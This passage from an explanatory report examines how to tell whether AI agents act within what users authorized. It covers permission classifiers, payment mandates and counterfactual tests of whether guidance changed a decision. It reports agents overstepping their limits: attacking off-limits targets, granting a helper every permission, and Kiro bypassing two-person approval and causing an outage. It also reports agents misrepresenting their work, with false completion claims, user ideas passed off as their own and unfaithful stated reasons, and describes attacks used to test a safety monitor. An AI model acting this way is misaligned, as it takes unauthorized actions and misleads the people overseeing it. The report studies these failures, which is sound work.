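The error rates also limit what an investigator can infer from a single block. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand overreaches. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten that overreached and about 40 that were harmless, so five blocks in six would be mistaken. The classifier may also block something the user did authorize, because it is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request. Conversely,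 an allowed action may have skipped the check because it was harmless enough. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions without adequate permission, so an unwanted but harmless edit inside the project folder would pass without being checked against the user's words.

### The August 2026 results

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and human review. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers also refused less often as they saw more prompts, with the rate falling from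 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless. But ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, so inattention isn't limited to the experiment. The larger limitation, for judging whether the user's words covered the action, is that the commands were clearly dangerous. The study therefore measured whether people and the classifier notice danger. In most of its earlier misses, the classifier had noticed the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

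A click on "approve" is stated guidance, and it formally covers the command on the screen. But if people approve nearly everything, the click is weak evidence that they understood what they were allowing. In the study, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented and only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may deserve rejection more often.

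Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use. A model graded each session on how much harm an action could do and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for it. Grading these separately distinguishes a dangerous action the user requested from one that went beyond the request. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

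Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a more hostile situation by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies only to Apollo's attacks, which are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

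Anthropic was evaluating its own product. It wrote the rules, chose most of the test data, commissioned the outside work and published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company was open about the 17%. But an independent group would need the transcripts to check how Anthropic decided which actions users had authorized. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

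### Permission that a shop can check

The classifier works inside one company's product. When an agent spends money, the shop and the payment service also need to know what the user allowed, but they can't see the conversation. In Luitel's example, the user tells the agent to find a shirt but not buy it. The purchase can still go through because the agent holds an access token, a credential that lets software use an account, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The token gives the agent access to the checkout, while the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider.

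Luitel proposes an authorization record that accompanies the task. The provider keeps the user's original words and converts them into limits that other systems can enforce: search for 15 minutes, make no purchase, and give no other agent the power to spend. The user reviews and approves these limits before the agent starts. The provider then signs a record that links the account, the agent, the task and the limits. At checkout, the shop verifies the signature and compares the proposed purchase with the limits, so it refuses the shirt purchase even though the token is valid.

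The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, implements part of this design. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, now hosts work on standardising it. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed permissions called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the contents of a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

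If the user is present, the merchant signs the final basket and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run predictable code with no language model. If the user will be away, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to first repeat back what it thinks the user wants it to buy. The user approves this with a fingerprint or similar check and signs an "open" mandate containing the conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs a "closed" mandate for that basket with its own key. The merchant checks that the mandate contains the correct cryptographic hash of the basket and tests the basket against every condition it has received.

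Under these rules, a merchant must receive a suitable Checkout Mandate before it completes a sale. The user who asked only for a search would not have signed one, so a merchant that followed the rules would refuse to sell the shirt, even if it never saw the words "do not buy it". A shop that accepts an ordinary access token without a mandate could still make the sale.

An agent could also treat one approval as a standing one and use an old permission for a new purchase. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also prohibits an agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous one has been rejected, so that one permission can't support several different purchases.

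### Turning words into limits

The merchant can check precisely whether a basket meets the limits, but the limits are only as accurate as the agent's interpretation of what the user wants. In AP2, the shopping agent makes this interpretation before drafting the mandates, and the specification leaves it out of scope. The language model therefore handles the step that most needs judgment, before any cryptography is applied.

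A sample record from an earlier version of AP2 leaves much of the user's request unspecified. It keeps the user's sentence, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size," and adds a requirement that the shoes be refundable and an expiration date for the permission. The fields for merchants and specific products are empty, and the user doesn't have to confirm the basket. No software can test a basket against the word "cool", and the record doesn't give the size as a number. Almost any refundable purchase might satisfy the structured fields, even if a person comparing it with the sentence would object.

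Other requests can be only partly translated into exact limits. The AP2 documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number and the price are easy to specify exactly, but "close to the main stage" has to be turned into a list of seating areas or left out. If the agent lists the whole front half of the hall, a seat in row 30 would pass the merchant's check but still not be what the user meant. The protocol lets a merchant who is unsure about a request call the user back to confirm it, but this helps only if the merchant notices the problem.

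The agent can also make a limit too narrow. Suppose the office manager asks for toner from whichever supplier delivers faster, and the agent drafts a mandate that names only supplier A. If the model chose A because it came first in the list, its reflex is now part of the limits. The office manager signs, the agent orders from A, and the recorded order exactly matches the signed permission.

People could disagree about whether that signature makes up for a bad translation. The office manager saw the name and approved it, so the mandate is stated guidance as much as the original sentence is, and it would be hard to argue that the merchant should have refused the order. But people approve routine prompts without much thought, and a limit the user hardly read is poor evidence of what they wanted. An investigator should therefore compare the limits with both the original words and the purchase.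 If the purchase breaks a limit, the check at the shop failed. If it keeps to limits that don't fit the words, either the translation or the user's approval of it was at fault. Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request so that this comparison is possible.

AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw, but the specification leaves others to resolve disputes, including those over who pays for a mistaken purchase.

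American law hasn't filled the gap. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, and it had not become law when Luitel discussed it in late August. The bill would generally require an agent with delegated access to a user's accounts to keep real-time records of what it does for that user. It would also require the delegation to be documented, limited and revocable, and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user delegated authority. It would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service. NIST's first project on agent identity and permission, outlined in February 2026, concentrates on agents inside organisations and postpones work on those from untrusted outside sources.

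### How well agents keep to their scope

Developers also test whether a model stays within its permission when no classifier is there to stop it. OpenAI built one such test from very difficult hacking exercises. Each exercise named a system the agent was allowed to attack, and OpenAI placed an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits target in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and also 0% for Astra. OpenAI cautions that a zero in this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

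The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the stated scope didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the scope explicitly ruled out internet access. The model often discussed the scope in its chain of thought and attacked anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases even after recognising them as automated. Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real system.

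The drop from 60 to 2 shows that it makes a large difference whether a limit is stated or only implied. The agent has to infer an unstated limit from the purpose of the task, while a clear prohibition leaves it little to interpret.

A more relevant test for an agent like the office manager's uses ordinary office software. OpenAI gave its models tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, though each task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%. With a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the figures fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The large drop for Sol, the older model, suggests that much of its overreach came from failing to ask. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, so these aren't rates for normal use.

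To get closer to normal use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions and let each model write the next turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of the older model's (0.135%). In one flagged case, an employee had asked for an hourly helper that would repair failing code checks. Astra set one up but gave it every available permission across several connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. The request covered creating the helper and giving it some access, but not all the access Astra gave it.

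Permission can also change while an agent is working. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added results for "dots", its continuously running agents, to the system card. When testers changed the scope or permissions partway through a task, the agent passed 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. In a harder test, the agent worked through a series of related tasks whose limits often shifted without the user saying so. It exceeded its scope in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the breaches was severe. Some consisted of carrying information from one task into another.

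OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's classifier, Auto-review, uses a second model to examine risky commands. In tests for dots, it did somewhat worse when the user's authorization was ambiguous than in the other categories. The test had only 30 synthetic cases per category, but the weakness resembles the one Anthropic found. Both companies' reviewers have trouble judging how far a user's apparent consent extends.

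Overreach also happens outside tests. Wang and colleagues classified 261 public incidents as boundary violations, meaning that the system went beyond what the user had delegated. In 170 of them, the user was involved at every step, as when a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In the other 91, the system was leading the task. Boundary violations made up about 38% of the incidents in each setting.

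A separate category of 44 incidents covers permission that spread over time from its original purpose to other activities. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Kiro's valid credentials made the action appear authorized, but the engineer hadn't decided to take it.

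An incident can belong to both categories, so adding the two numbers would count some cases twice. Wang and colleagues also define a boundary violation by what the user understood, which can differ from a fair reading of what the user said. If the office manager writes "order toner" but privately expects to see a quote first, placing the order might violate that expectation even though it fits what the manager wrote.

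### Covered actions chosen by reflex

Suppose the office manager tells the agent to reorder toner when it runs low and to prefer the faster supplier. The agent orders ten cartridges from supplier A, which delivers in two days. The instruction covers the order, so a classifier comparing the order with the instruction should not block it. A merchant could also verify a signed mandate for the order.

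All of this would still be true if the model had taken the first offer in the list without comparing delivery times. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block a dangerous action whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own, and a mandate limits the purchase but doesn't test how the agent chose within those limits. Coverage is therefore easier to check than the basis for the decision, because nobody has to know how the model decided.

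## Whether the guidance changed the decision

An agent acting on reflex alone can still place an order that fits the office manager's instruction, so an investigator has to test whether the manager's preference for fast delivery changed the agent's choice. In a counterfactual test, the investigator reruns the purchase with and without the preference and compares the results.

### Four versions of one purchase

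The investigator first restores the context window as it stood before the agent chose, with the system prompt, the request for toner and the two offers, A's with faster delivery and B's at a slightly lower price. The investigator then prepares four versions, or arms, that differ only in the office manager's sentence about delivery:

- The guided arm keeps the sentence, which asks for the supplier that delivers faster.
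- The unguided arm leaves it out.
- The reversed arm asks for the cheaper supplier instead.
- The reworded arm expresses the original preference differently, for instance "go with whoever can get it here sooner".

Each arm needs many runs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, so the same input can lead to A on one run and B on the next. The share of runs that end in an order from A is the arm's choice rate. The effect of the guidance is a difference between two choice rates:

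effect = P(A | original guidance) − P(A | guidance removed or altered).

The unguided arm measures the reflex only for this purchase, with these offers in this order. Measuring it more generally requires varying the situation too. Allouah and colleagues did this for shopping agents by generating 500 random scenarios per product category. They shuffled the eight products on the page, attached tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and altered prices, ratings and review counts. An investigator could likewise swap the suppliers' positions in half the runs of every arm.

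The reworded arm shows whether the model responds to the meaning of the guidance or to a particular word. If A is called Rapid Office and the model chooses by name, "faster" might make it choose A more often while "get it here sooner" does not.

A complementary test keeps the guidance the same and changes the facts it refers to. If the investigator swaps the two delivery times and the agent still orders from A, it was not choosing by delivery time. AiValuations, a company that sells such evaluations, describes a similar test in *When AI Systems Make Decisions*. It gave two unnamed models written rules for insurance applications, with an applicant's risk score ranked first, and 150 pairs of applicants who differed in one attribute. Changing the risk score never changed the smaller model's decision, but changing employment from stable to unstable always did, even though the rules ranked employment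 third. The design is sound, though the company's own article is weak evidence about models in general.

### Removal and reversal

Suppose the agent picks A, the faster supplier, in 90% of runs when the office manager asks for the faster one, 80% when the manager gives no guidance, and 55% when the manager asks for the cheaper one. Removing the guidance lowers the rate by 10 percentage points, and reversing it lowers the rate by 35.

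The removal effect is how much the guidance sentence added to a choice the model was already inclined to make, so it helps explain this order. The reversal effect is how far the choice moves when the office manager's wishes change, which matters for the next order.

A strong reflex limits the removal effect. If an agent chooses A, the faster supplier, in 80% of runs without guidance, an instruction to prefer speed can raise that rate by at most 20 points. An agent that always followed instructions would still show a reversal effect of 100 points, because it would always choose A when told to prefer speed and never when told to prefer price. The agent in the example falls well short of that, since it still chooses A in 55% of runs when told to prefer price.

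An investigator who ran only the guided arm might therefore conclude that the agent follows the guidance nine times in ten, while one who ran only the removal test might conclude that the guidance has little effect. Percentage points also understate effects near 100%, so the two instructions are closer in strength than their effects of 10 and 25 points suggest. On the log-odds scale of the choice model described earlier, ln(p/(1 − p)), asking for speed raises A's score by 0.81 and asking for a low price lowers it by 1.19.

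### How many runs

A difference of 10 points is hard to see in a small sample. With 20 runs per arm, the expected result is 18 orders from A against 16, which chance could easily produce. To plan the test, the investigator chooses a significance level, the chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and a power, the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. For two choice rates p₁ and p₀ with average p̄, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

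n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.90, p₀ = 0.80 and p̄ = 0.85, the numerator is about 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, so each arm needs about 200 runs. Detecting the 35-point reversal effect takes only about 25 runs per arm. With 200 runs per arm, an observed 10-point difference still has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points.

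These runs all repeat one purchase. A general claim about how the agent treats guidance needs many different purchases, because the effect varies between them. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, simulated this problem for an experiment with 17 programming tasks and found that detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would have taken about 120 to 200 tasks. Running the same tasks ten times instead of three raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. That is a large gain, though still not enough, so the simulation doesn't quite support Khatri's conclusion that extra repeats barely help.

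### From rates to one order

Choice rates are measured over many runs, so they don't directly show whether a single order was placed "as you asked". The probability of necessity, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999, connects the rates to the single order. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the share of guided orders from A that would have gone to B without the guidance.

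No experiment can measure this share directly, because each run happens either with the guidance or without it. The choice rates still limit it. Suppose that everything else about a run, including its random draws, would be the same in either case. Every run then belongs to one of four types. Let *a* be the share that choose A either way, *b* the share that choose A only with the guidance, *c* the share that choose A only without it, and *d* the share that choose B either way. The two choice rates give

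a + b = 0.90,

a + c = 0.80,

a + b + c + d = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* = 0.10 + *c*. The first and third give *c* + *d* = 0.10, so *c* is between 0 and 0.10, and *b* is between 0.10 and 0.20. The probability of necessity is *b* as a share of all guided orders from A, or *b*/0.90, which is between 11% and 22%.

| Type of run | Guidance needed least often | Guidance needed most often |
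|---|---|---|
| A either way | 80% | 70% |
| A only with the guidance | 10% | 20% |
| A only without the guidance | 0% | 10% |
| B either way | 10% | 0% |
| Probability of necessity | 11% | 22% |

Both columns produce exactly the same choice rates, so more runs would not reveal which is right. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, proved the general version:

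max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

They also proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions or data. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that asking for speed never turns a run away from A. If it holds, *c* is zero and the probability of necessity is exactly 11%. Monotonicity is plausible here but not certain, because if B's page advertises "express service", the word "faster" might draw a few runs to B.

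At least 78% of the guided orders from A would thus have gone to A without the instruction. The office manager's sentence multiplies the rate of choosing A by only 1.125. For comparison, Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of harm before holding someone responsible, since the probability of necessity then exceeds one half. Far more of the orders depended on the instruction if the alternative is a request for the cheaper supplier. Replacing 80% with 55% puts the share that depended on the office manager wanting speed rather than a low price between 39% and 50%.

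The bounds can be more informative when the investigator knows more about the particular order. Suppose the list position explains the whole reflex. With A first, the agent always picks it, guided or not. With A second, the agent picks it in 80% of guided runs and 60% of unguided ones. If the two positions are equally common, the overall rates are still 90% and 80%. But the probability of necessity is zero for an order in which A came first, and between 25% and 50% for one in which it came second. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from extra measurements of this kind. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected.

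The formula also requires that guided and unguided runs differ only in the guidance. An investigator can ensure this by randomly choosing which runs receive it. Ordinary orders in a log may not meet this requirement, because people who ask for speed may more often have urgent jobs for which the agent would have chosen the faster supplier anyway.

Combining a log with an experiment can still show more than either alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug, using contrived numbers. In the experiment, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. That result alone shows only that the drug was necessary for at least 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the experiment, where people chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. At the experiment's death rate without the drug,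 28 of these 2,000 people would be expected to die if nobody took it. The people who avoided the drug already account for all 28, so none of the users who died would have died without it. A provider with both logs and replays could apply the same reasoning if the two cover the same kinds of orders.

### When guidance and reflex agree

In the example, between 70% and 80% of runs end with A whether or not the guidance is present. Some of these runs are overdetermined, meaning that the guidance and the reflex would each have been enough to produce A. Removing either one alone would not change the decision, so neither counts as a cause under a strict test of necessity.

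In other runs of the same type, the guidance has no effect, and the removal test can't distinguish these from the overdetermined ones. To do that, the investigator has to make the reflex and the guidance favor different options, for example by listing A last or swapping the delivery times. If the agent then follows the instruction, the instruction can be enough on its own to determine the choice.

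Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which measures part of this, is the share of unguided orders from B that would have gone to A if the office manager had expressed the preference. With the same four types, it equals *b* divided by the 20% of unguided runs that end with B, which gives between 50% and 100%. The instruction was therefore seldom necessary, but it would have corrected at least half of the cases where the reflex led to the slower supplier.

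Neither probability describes how the model reached its choice. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that both are too crude for outcomes with several stages, where the steps between cause and effect matter. In the original situation, an agent that compared delivery times because of the instruction can make the same choices, equally often, as one that took the first offer. Only changing the situation or taking measurements inside the model could tell them apart.

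### Fixing the random draws

Software usually draws tokens with a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. An investigator could therefore run the agent with and without the guidance, using the same seed. Comparing the two runs would seem to show whether the guidance changed a single order.

Sharing seeds can reduce noise in the comparison, but whether the choices in an individual pair differ depends partly on how the software assigns random numbers to choices. Suppose the software draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, and the model chooses A in the guided version whenever *u* is below 0.90. In the unguided version, the software could assign A the numbers below 0.80. Then only runs with *u* between 0.80 and 0.90 choose A only with the guidance, and the probability of necessity is 11%. The software could equally assign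 A the numbers from 0.20 upward, which is also 80% of them. Then runs with *u* below 0.20 choose A only with the guidance, and the probability of necessity is 22%.

Both conventions for arranging the options give the same choice rates, so the user would never notice the difference. Fixing the seed gives a definite answer about whether the guidance changed the decision in one piece of software, but that answer depends partly on how a programmer arranged the options. In a real agent, removing a sentence also changes the later text, so the two runs may soon use the same random number for unrelated words.

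Another approach is to set the temperature, which controls how much the draws vary, to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, do this to find out which inputs influence a decision before they test whether the model's explanation mentions them. They write the decision as

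Y = f(X, U),

where X is the prompt and U stands for everything else that affects the outcome, including the model's tendencies and the random draws. They insert a word or phrase into X and count it as influential if Y changes. In one of their illustrations, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report, and adding "secretly" might change the model's explanation of his motive from helpfulness to taking credit.

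Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, so a change in Y can be attributed to the insertion. But an agent that chooses A in 90% of guided runs and 80% of unguided runs may well choose A with or without guidance at temperature zero, and the test would then miss the effect. If the original order came from a run with random draws, a test at temperature zero also examines a different decision procedure from the one that produced the order.

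### Experiments with written rules

Most published tests of this kind use coding agents, which read standing instructions from a file in the project, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The effect of these instructions ranges from almost total to undetectable, depending on the default behavior they have to override and what the researchers measure.

The largest effects come from direct conflicts. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the project's instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, each added a feature to every project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file included an instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation. This instruction raised the share of the agents'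 choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Xu and Wu also controlled for the reflex by including each of the 16 kinds of convention in both directions. A model that preferred one logging method, for example, would match the code in about half the projects and gain no overall advantage. Both arms included the outdated project file, so the 87-point difference is the effect of adding one sentence when a contrary instruction was already present.

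*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) compares the effects of a written rule and a code example on two models extending projects in which all the existing code went against the target convention. Without guidance, the models never adopted the target (0 of 60 runs). They adopted it in 59 of 60 runs with a written rule and in 38 of 60 with a code example alone. For one of the conventions, an example worked in all 15 runs with GPT-6 Sol and in none of 15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so pooling the results hides a sharp difference between the models.

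*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured the reflex separately by rerunning coding tasks on nine models with a rule withheld. It labelled a rule as opposing the default when results from at least five of the nine models supported that label, and used existing annotations for rules without usable results. It then scored 12 models on 60 assignments, with three rounds each. Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, but every model scored lower on rules that opposed the defaults, by an average of 5.81 points relative to its overall compliance. The gap is about 12 points when these rules are compared with the remaining ones, because they make up just over half of the scored cases and so lower the overall figure too.

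That shortfall is only a rough estimate of how much apparent obedience is coincidence. The label reflects what most of the nine models do, and a particular model's reflex may differ. A language model also helped judge 86.8% of the results, and when the researchers tried another judge on a small sample, the two agreed only 62.1% of the time. The direction of the result still seems secure, since the gap was 13.09 points among cases that software could check by fixed rules.

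Other studies find that instruction files barely change whether an agent succeeds. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on real programming tasks with no file, with the full file in the prompt, or with reference pages to consult on demand. Success rates stayed between 53% and 59% in all three conditions. But the file did seem to affect testing in one project, where it warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite 3.67 times per task without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the reference pages. This part of the analysis covers only a few tasks and Khatri calls it exploratory, but it shows that guidance can change how an agent tests its code without changing whether the code works. An investigator therefore has to decide in advance which decision to measure.

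*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) reports that agents in an earlier study by Gloaguen and colleagues followed their instruction files closely. This led them to explore and test more, but success rates generally fell and costs rose by over 20%. Khatri describes the same study as finding no significant effect on success. On either account, a lack of improvement in results is not evidence that an agent ignored its instructions.

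### Experiments with bad advice

Good guidance often recommends what a capable agent would do anyway, so a decision that matches it may not show that the guidance had any effect. Bad advice avoids this problem, because an agent that solves a task on its own has no other reason to take the wrong approach. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used bad advice to test five models on six sets of tasks, including software repairs, customer service and exam questions. For most of the sets, a language model that had seen the correct solution wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, beginning "I think", and the researchers added it to the user's request. The original goal stayed the same, so the agent was free to ignore the suggestion.

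Performance fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task set. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks, where its success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant. In simulated airline service, where customers wrongly believed, for instance, that an upgrade to business class would solve their problems, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell from 90% to 42%.

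The researchers also report the drop in success rate among tasks that each model had solved without the advice, which they say isolates the effect of the advice. This drop probably overstates the effect, because the models ran at temperature 1.0 and would fail some of those tasks on a second attempt even without advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash's results on one set of software repairs are consistent with this. Its overall success rate rose slightly with the advice, from 61.5% to 63.0%, but it failed 6.5% of the tasks it had previously solved. Running each model twice without the advice would measure how much of the drop is due to chance.

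XYEval also documents the reverse of a false "as you asked", in which the agent presents the user's idea as its own. In a set of software repairs, Wu and colleagues used a language model to find statements in which the agent claimed an idea as its own, then checked whether the idea was the user's misleading suggestion. Both models they examined claimed that idea more than twice as often in runs that contained the suggestion as in runs that did not. In one case, the user proposed cleaning up the text in a username field, and the agent later wrote that it had "initially" thought this was a data-cleaning problem.

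An agent can therefore hide the user's influence as well as invent it. If the office manager remarks that A is probably quicker and the agent reports that it chose A based on its own analysis, removing the remark might still change the order. Investigators will miss these cases if they test only the decisions that agents attribute to users.

Wu and colleagues also told two Gemini models to follow the user's suggestions exactly. The models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the software tasks, partly because running the tests led them to correct course. The final outcome can therefore understate how much a suggestion influenced the steps along the way.

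### Which passage made the difference

The office manager's sentence is one of many passages in the context window. Context attribution extends the counterfactual test to all of them by estimating how much each contributed to an output. One example is the influence score that singled out the gaming-laptop message in the family finance case.

The simplest method removes one passage at a time and measures the change, but it fails when guidance appears twice. Suppose the office manager's message and the preference file both state the preference for speed, and either is enough to raise how often the agent makes the choice from 80% to 90%. Removing only one leaves the rate at 90%, so each passage gets a score of zero, even though removing both would lower the rate to 80%.

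A fairer method averages a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. Whichever of the two is added first contributes 10 points and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 5. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It requires a choice rate for every combination of passages. Twenty passages have over a million combinations, so investigators usually test a random selection.

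The agent may also repeat the user's preference in its own text. If it has already written that the user wants fast delivery, deleting the office manager's sentence leaves the preference in the context window, so the test would show little effect. The investigator has to restart the run from before the agent first mentioned the preference, or remove the agent's mentions as well.

### The limits of a rerun

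Edited prompts may look unnatural, and a model might react to that. Cheah and colleagues reduce this risk by generating several candidate insertions and keeping the one that a language model ranks as most natural. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of editing by splitting software problem reports into facts and suggestions, then reassembling them with the original suggestions. This lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate only from 77.2% to 76.6%. Substituting misleading suggestions lowered it to 68.8%, so the editing itself explains little of the larger drop.

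Deleting a sentence of guidance also shortens the prompt, moves other text, and removes a sign that the user cares about the choice at all. Replacing the sentence with neutral text of similar length helps to separate these effects from the effect of its meaning. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents no file, a 278-word rules file or a neutral file of the same length. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of hidden tests with no file, 67.7% with the rules and 100% with the neutral file, so the content of the rules caused the drop, not the extra text. The agent had followed a rule about adding a safeguard against duplicate requests, which conflicted with another rule to do exactly what the task asked.

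The position of guidance can also matter, though the evidence is mixed. In a separate experiment with conflicting rules, Huang and colleagues found that instructions in system prompts, project files and user messages generally prevailed over those in tool descriptions. But *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites work in which the length, structure and placement of instructions barely affected compliance. An investigator should therefore put any replacement sentence where the original stood.

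Once two runs make different searches, they get different results, and their later decisions can't be compared step by step. To measure the guidance's direct effect on one decision, the investigator can keep everything before that decision fixed and change only the guidance. Rerunning the whole task with the changed guidance measures the total effect, including any influence on which suppliers the agent found. The two effects can differ widely, so the investigator should state which one was measured. Later steps in a run also depend on earlier ones, so they don't count as independent evidence. For example, Dhuri found 11 steps in which Codex CLI claimed completion while failing most of the hidden tests, but they came from only four projects.

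The arms must also differ only in the guidance. In three of Dhuri's four security tests, a mistake in the script put the no-file and rules-file arms behind a filter that blocked forbidden requests, while the neutral-file arm ran without it. Dhuri reports that this made it impossible to test whether the rules changed the agents' behaviour in those tests. In three other runs, an agent called OpenCode listed the programs running on its machine and could see parts of the test equipment, which could lead an agent to behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

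Hosted models change, sometimes without the investigator's knowledge. Dhuri had registered one model for Codex CLI but received another, because the command that started the agent didn't name a model. OpenCode referred to a DeepSeek model by a general name that didn't show which version answered. Recording the served model with every run exposes some of these changes. Running the arms side by side also helps, because an update then affects them equally. *Precedent or Intent?* did this by running its arms in randomised blocks. Neither precaution restores access to a model that the provider has withdrawn.

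Even a perfect replay measures only what the agent tends to do in that situation. The probability of necessity turns this into a range for the original decision. For the toner order, the range is 11% to 22%, which doesn't settle whether the guidance changed that order. The range is much narrower when the rate is near 0% without the guidance and near 100% with it. In *Precedent or Intent?*, the written rule raised adoption from 0 of 60 runs to 59 of 60. Even if the true rate without the rule were 6%, about the highest that 60 failures allow at 95% confidence, the rule would have been necessary for about 94% of the choices that followed it.

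## Whether the model's stated reason is the real one

Suppose reruns show that the office manager's preference for fast delivery moved the order from supplier B to supplier A. The agent's report, "As you asked, I chose the faster one," can still be wrong about how the model chose, as in the earlier case where the model relied on the name Rapid Office. The report would then be unfaithful, because faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches the actual basis for the decision.

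### Plausible, consistent and faithful

A reason is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is consistent if it agrees with the decision and with everything else the agent has said. "A delivers in two days and B in five" is plausible, consistent and true. But if the model took the first offer in the list, the reason is unfaithful, because the delivery times played no part in the choice. "I took the first offer" would have been faithful, even though the office manager might have disliked that reason.

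A careful reader can judge from the text alone whether a stated reason is plausible and consistent, but judging whether it is faithful takes evidence about what produced the decision. Cheah and colleagues divide the problem into two questions. The first is whether an explanation reflects what drove the decision, and the second is whether the decision depended on the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Both questions apply to a chain of thought, but only the first applies to a report written after the decision, since later text can't have caused it.

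### Influences that explanations left out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading features into multiple-choice prompts, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), these features could influence the models' answers without a corresponding change in the stated reasoning.

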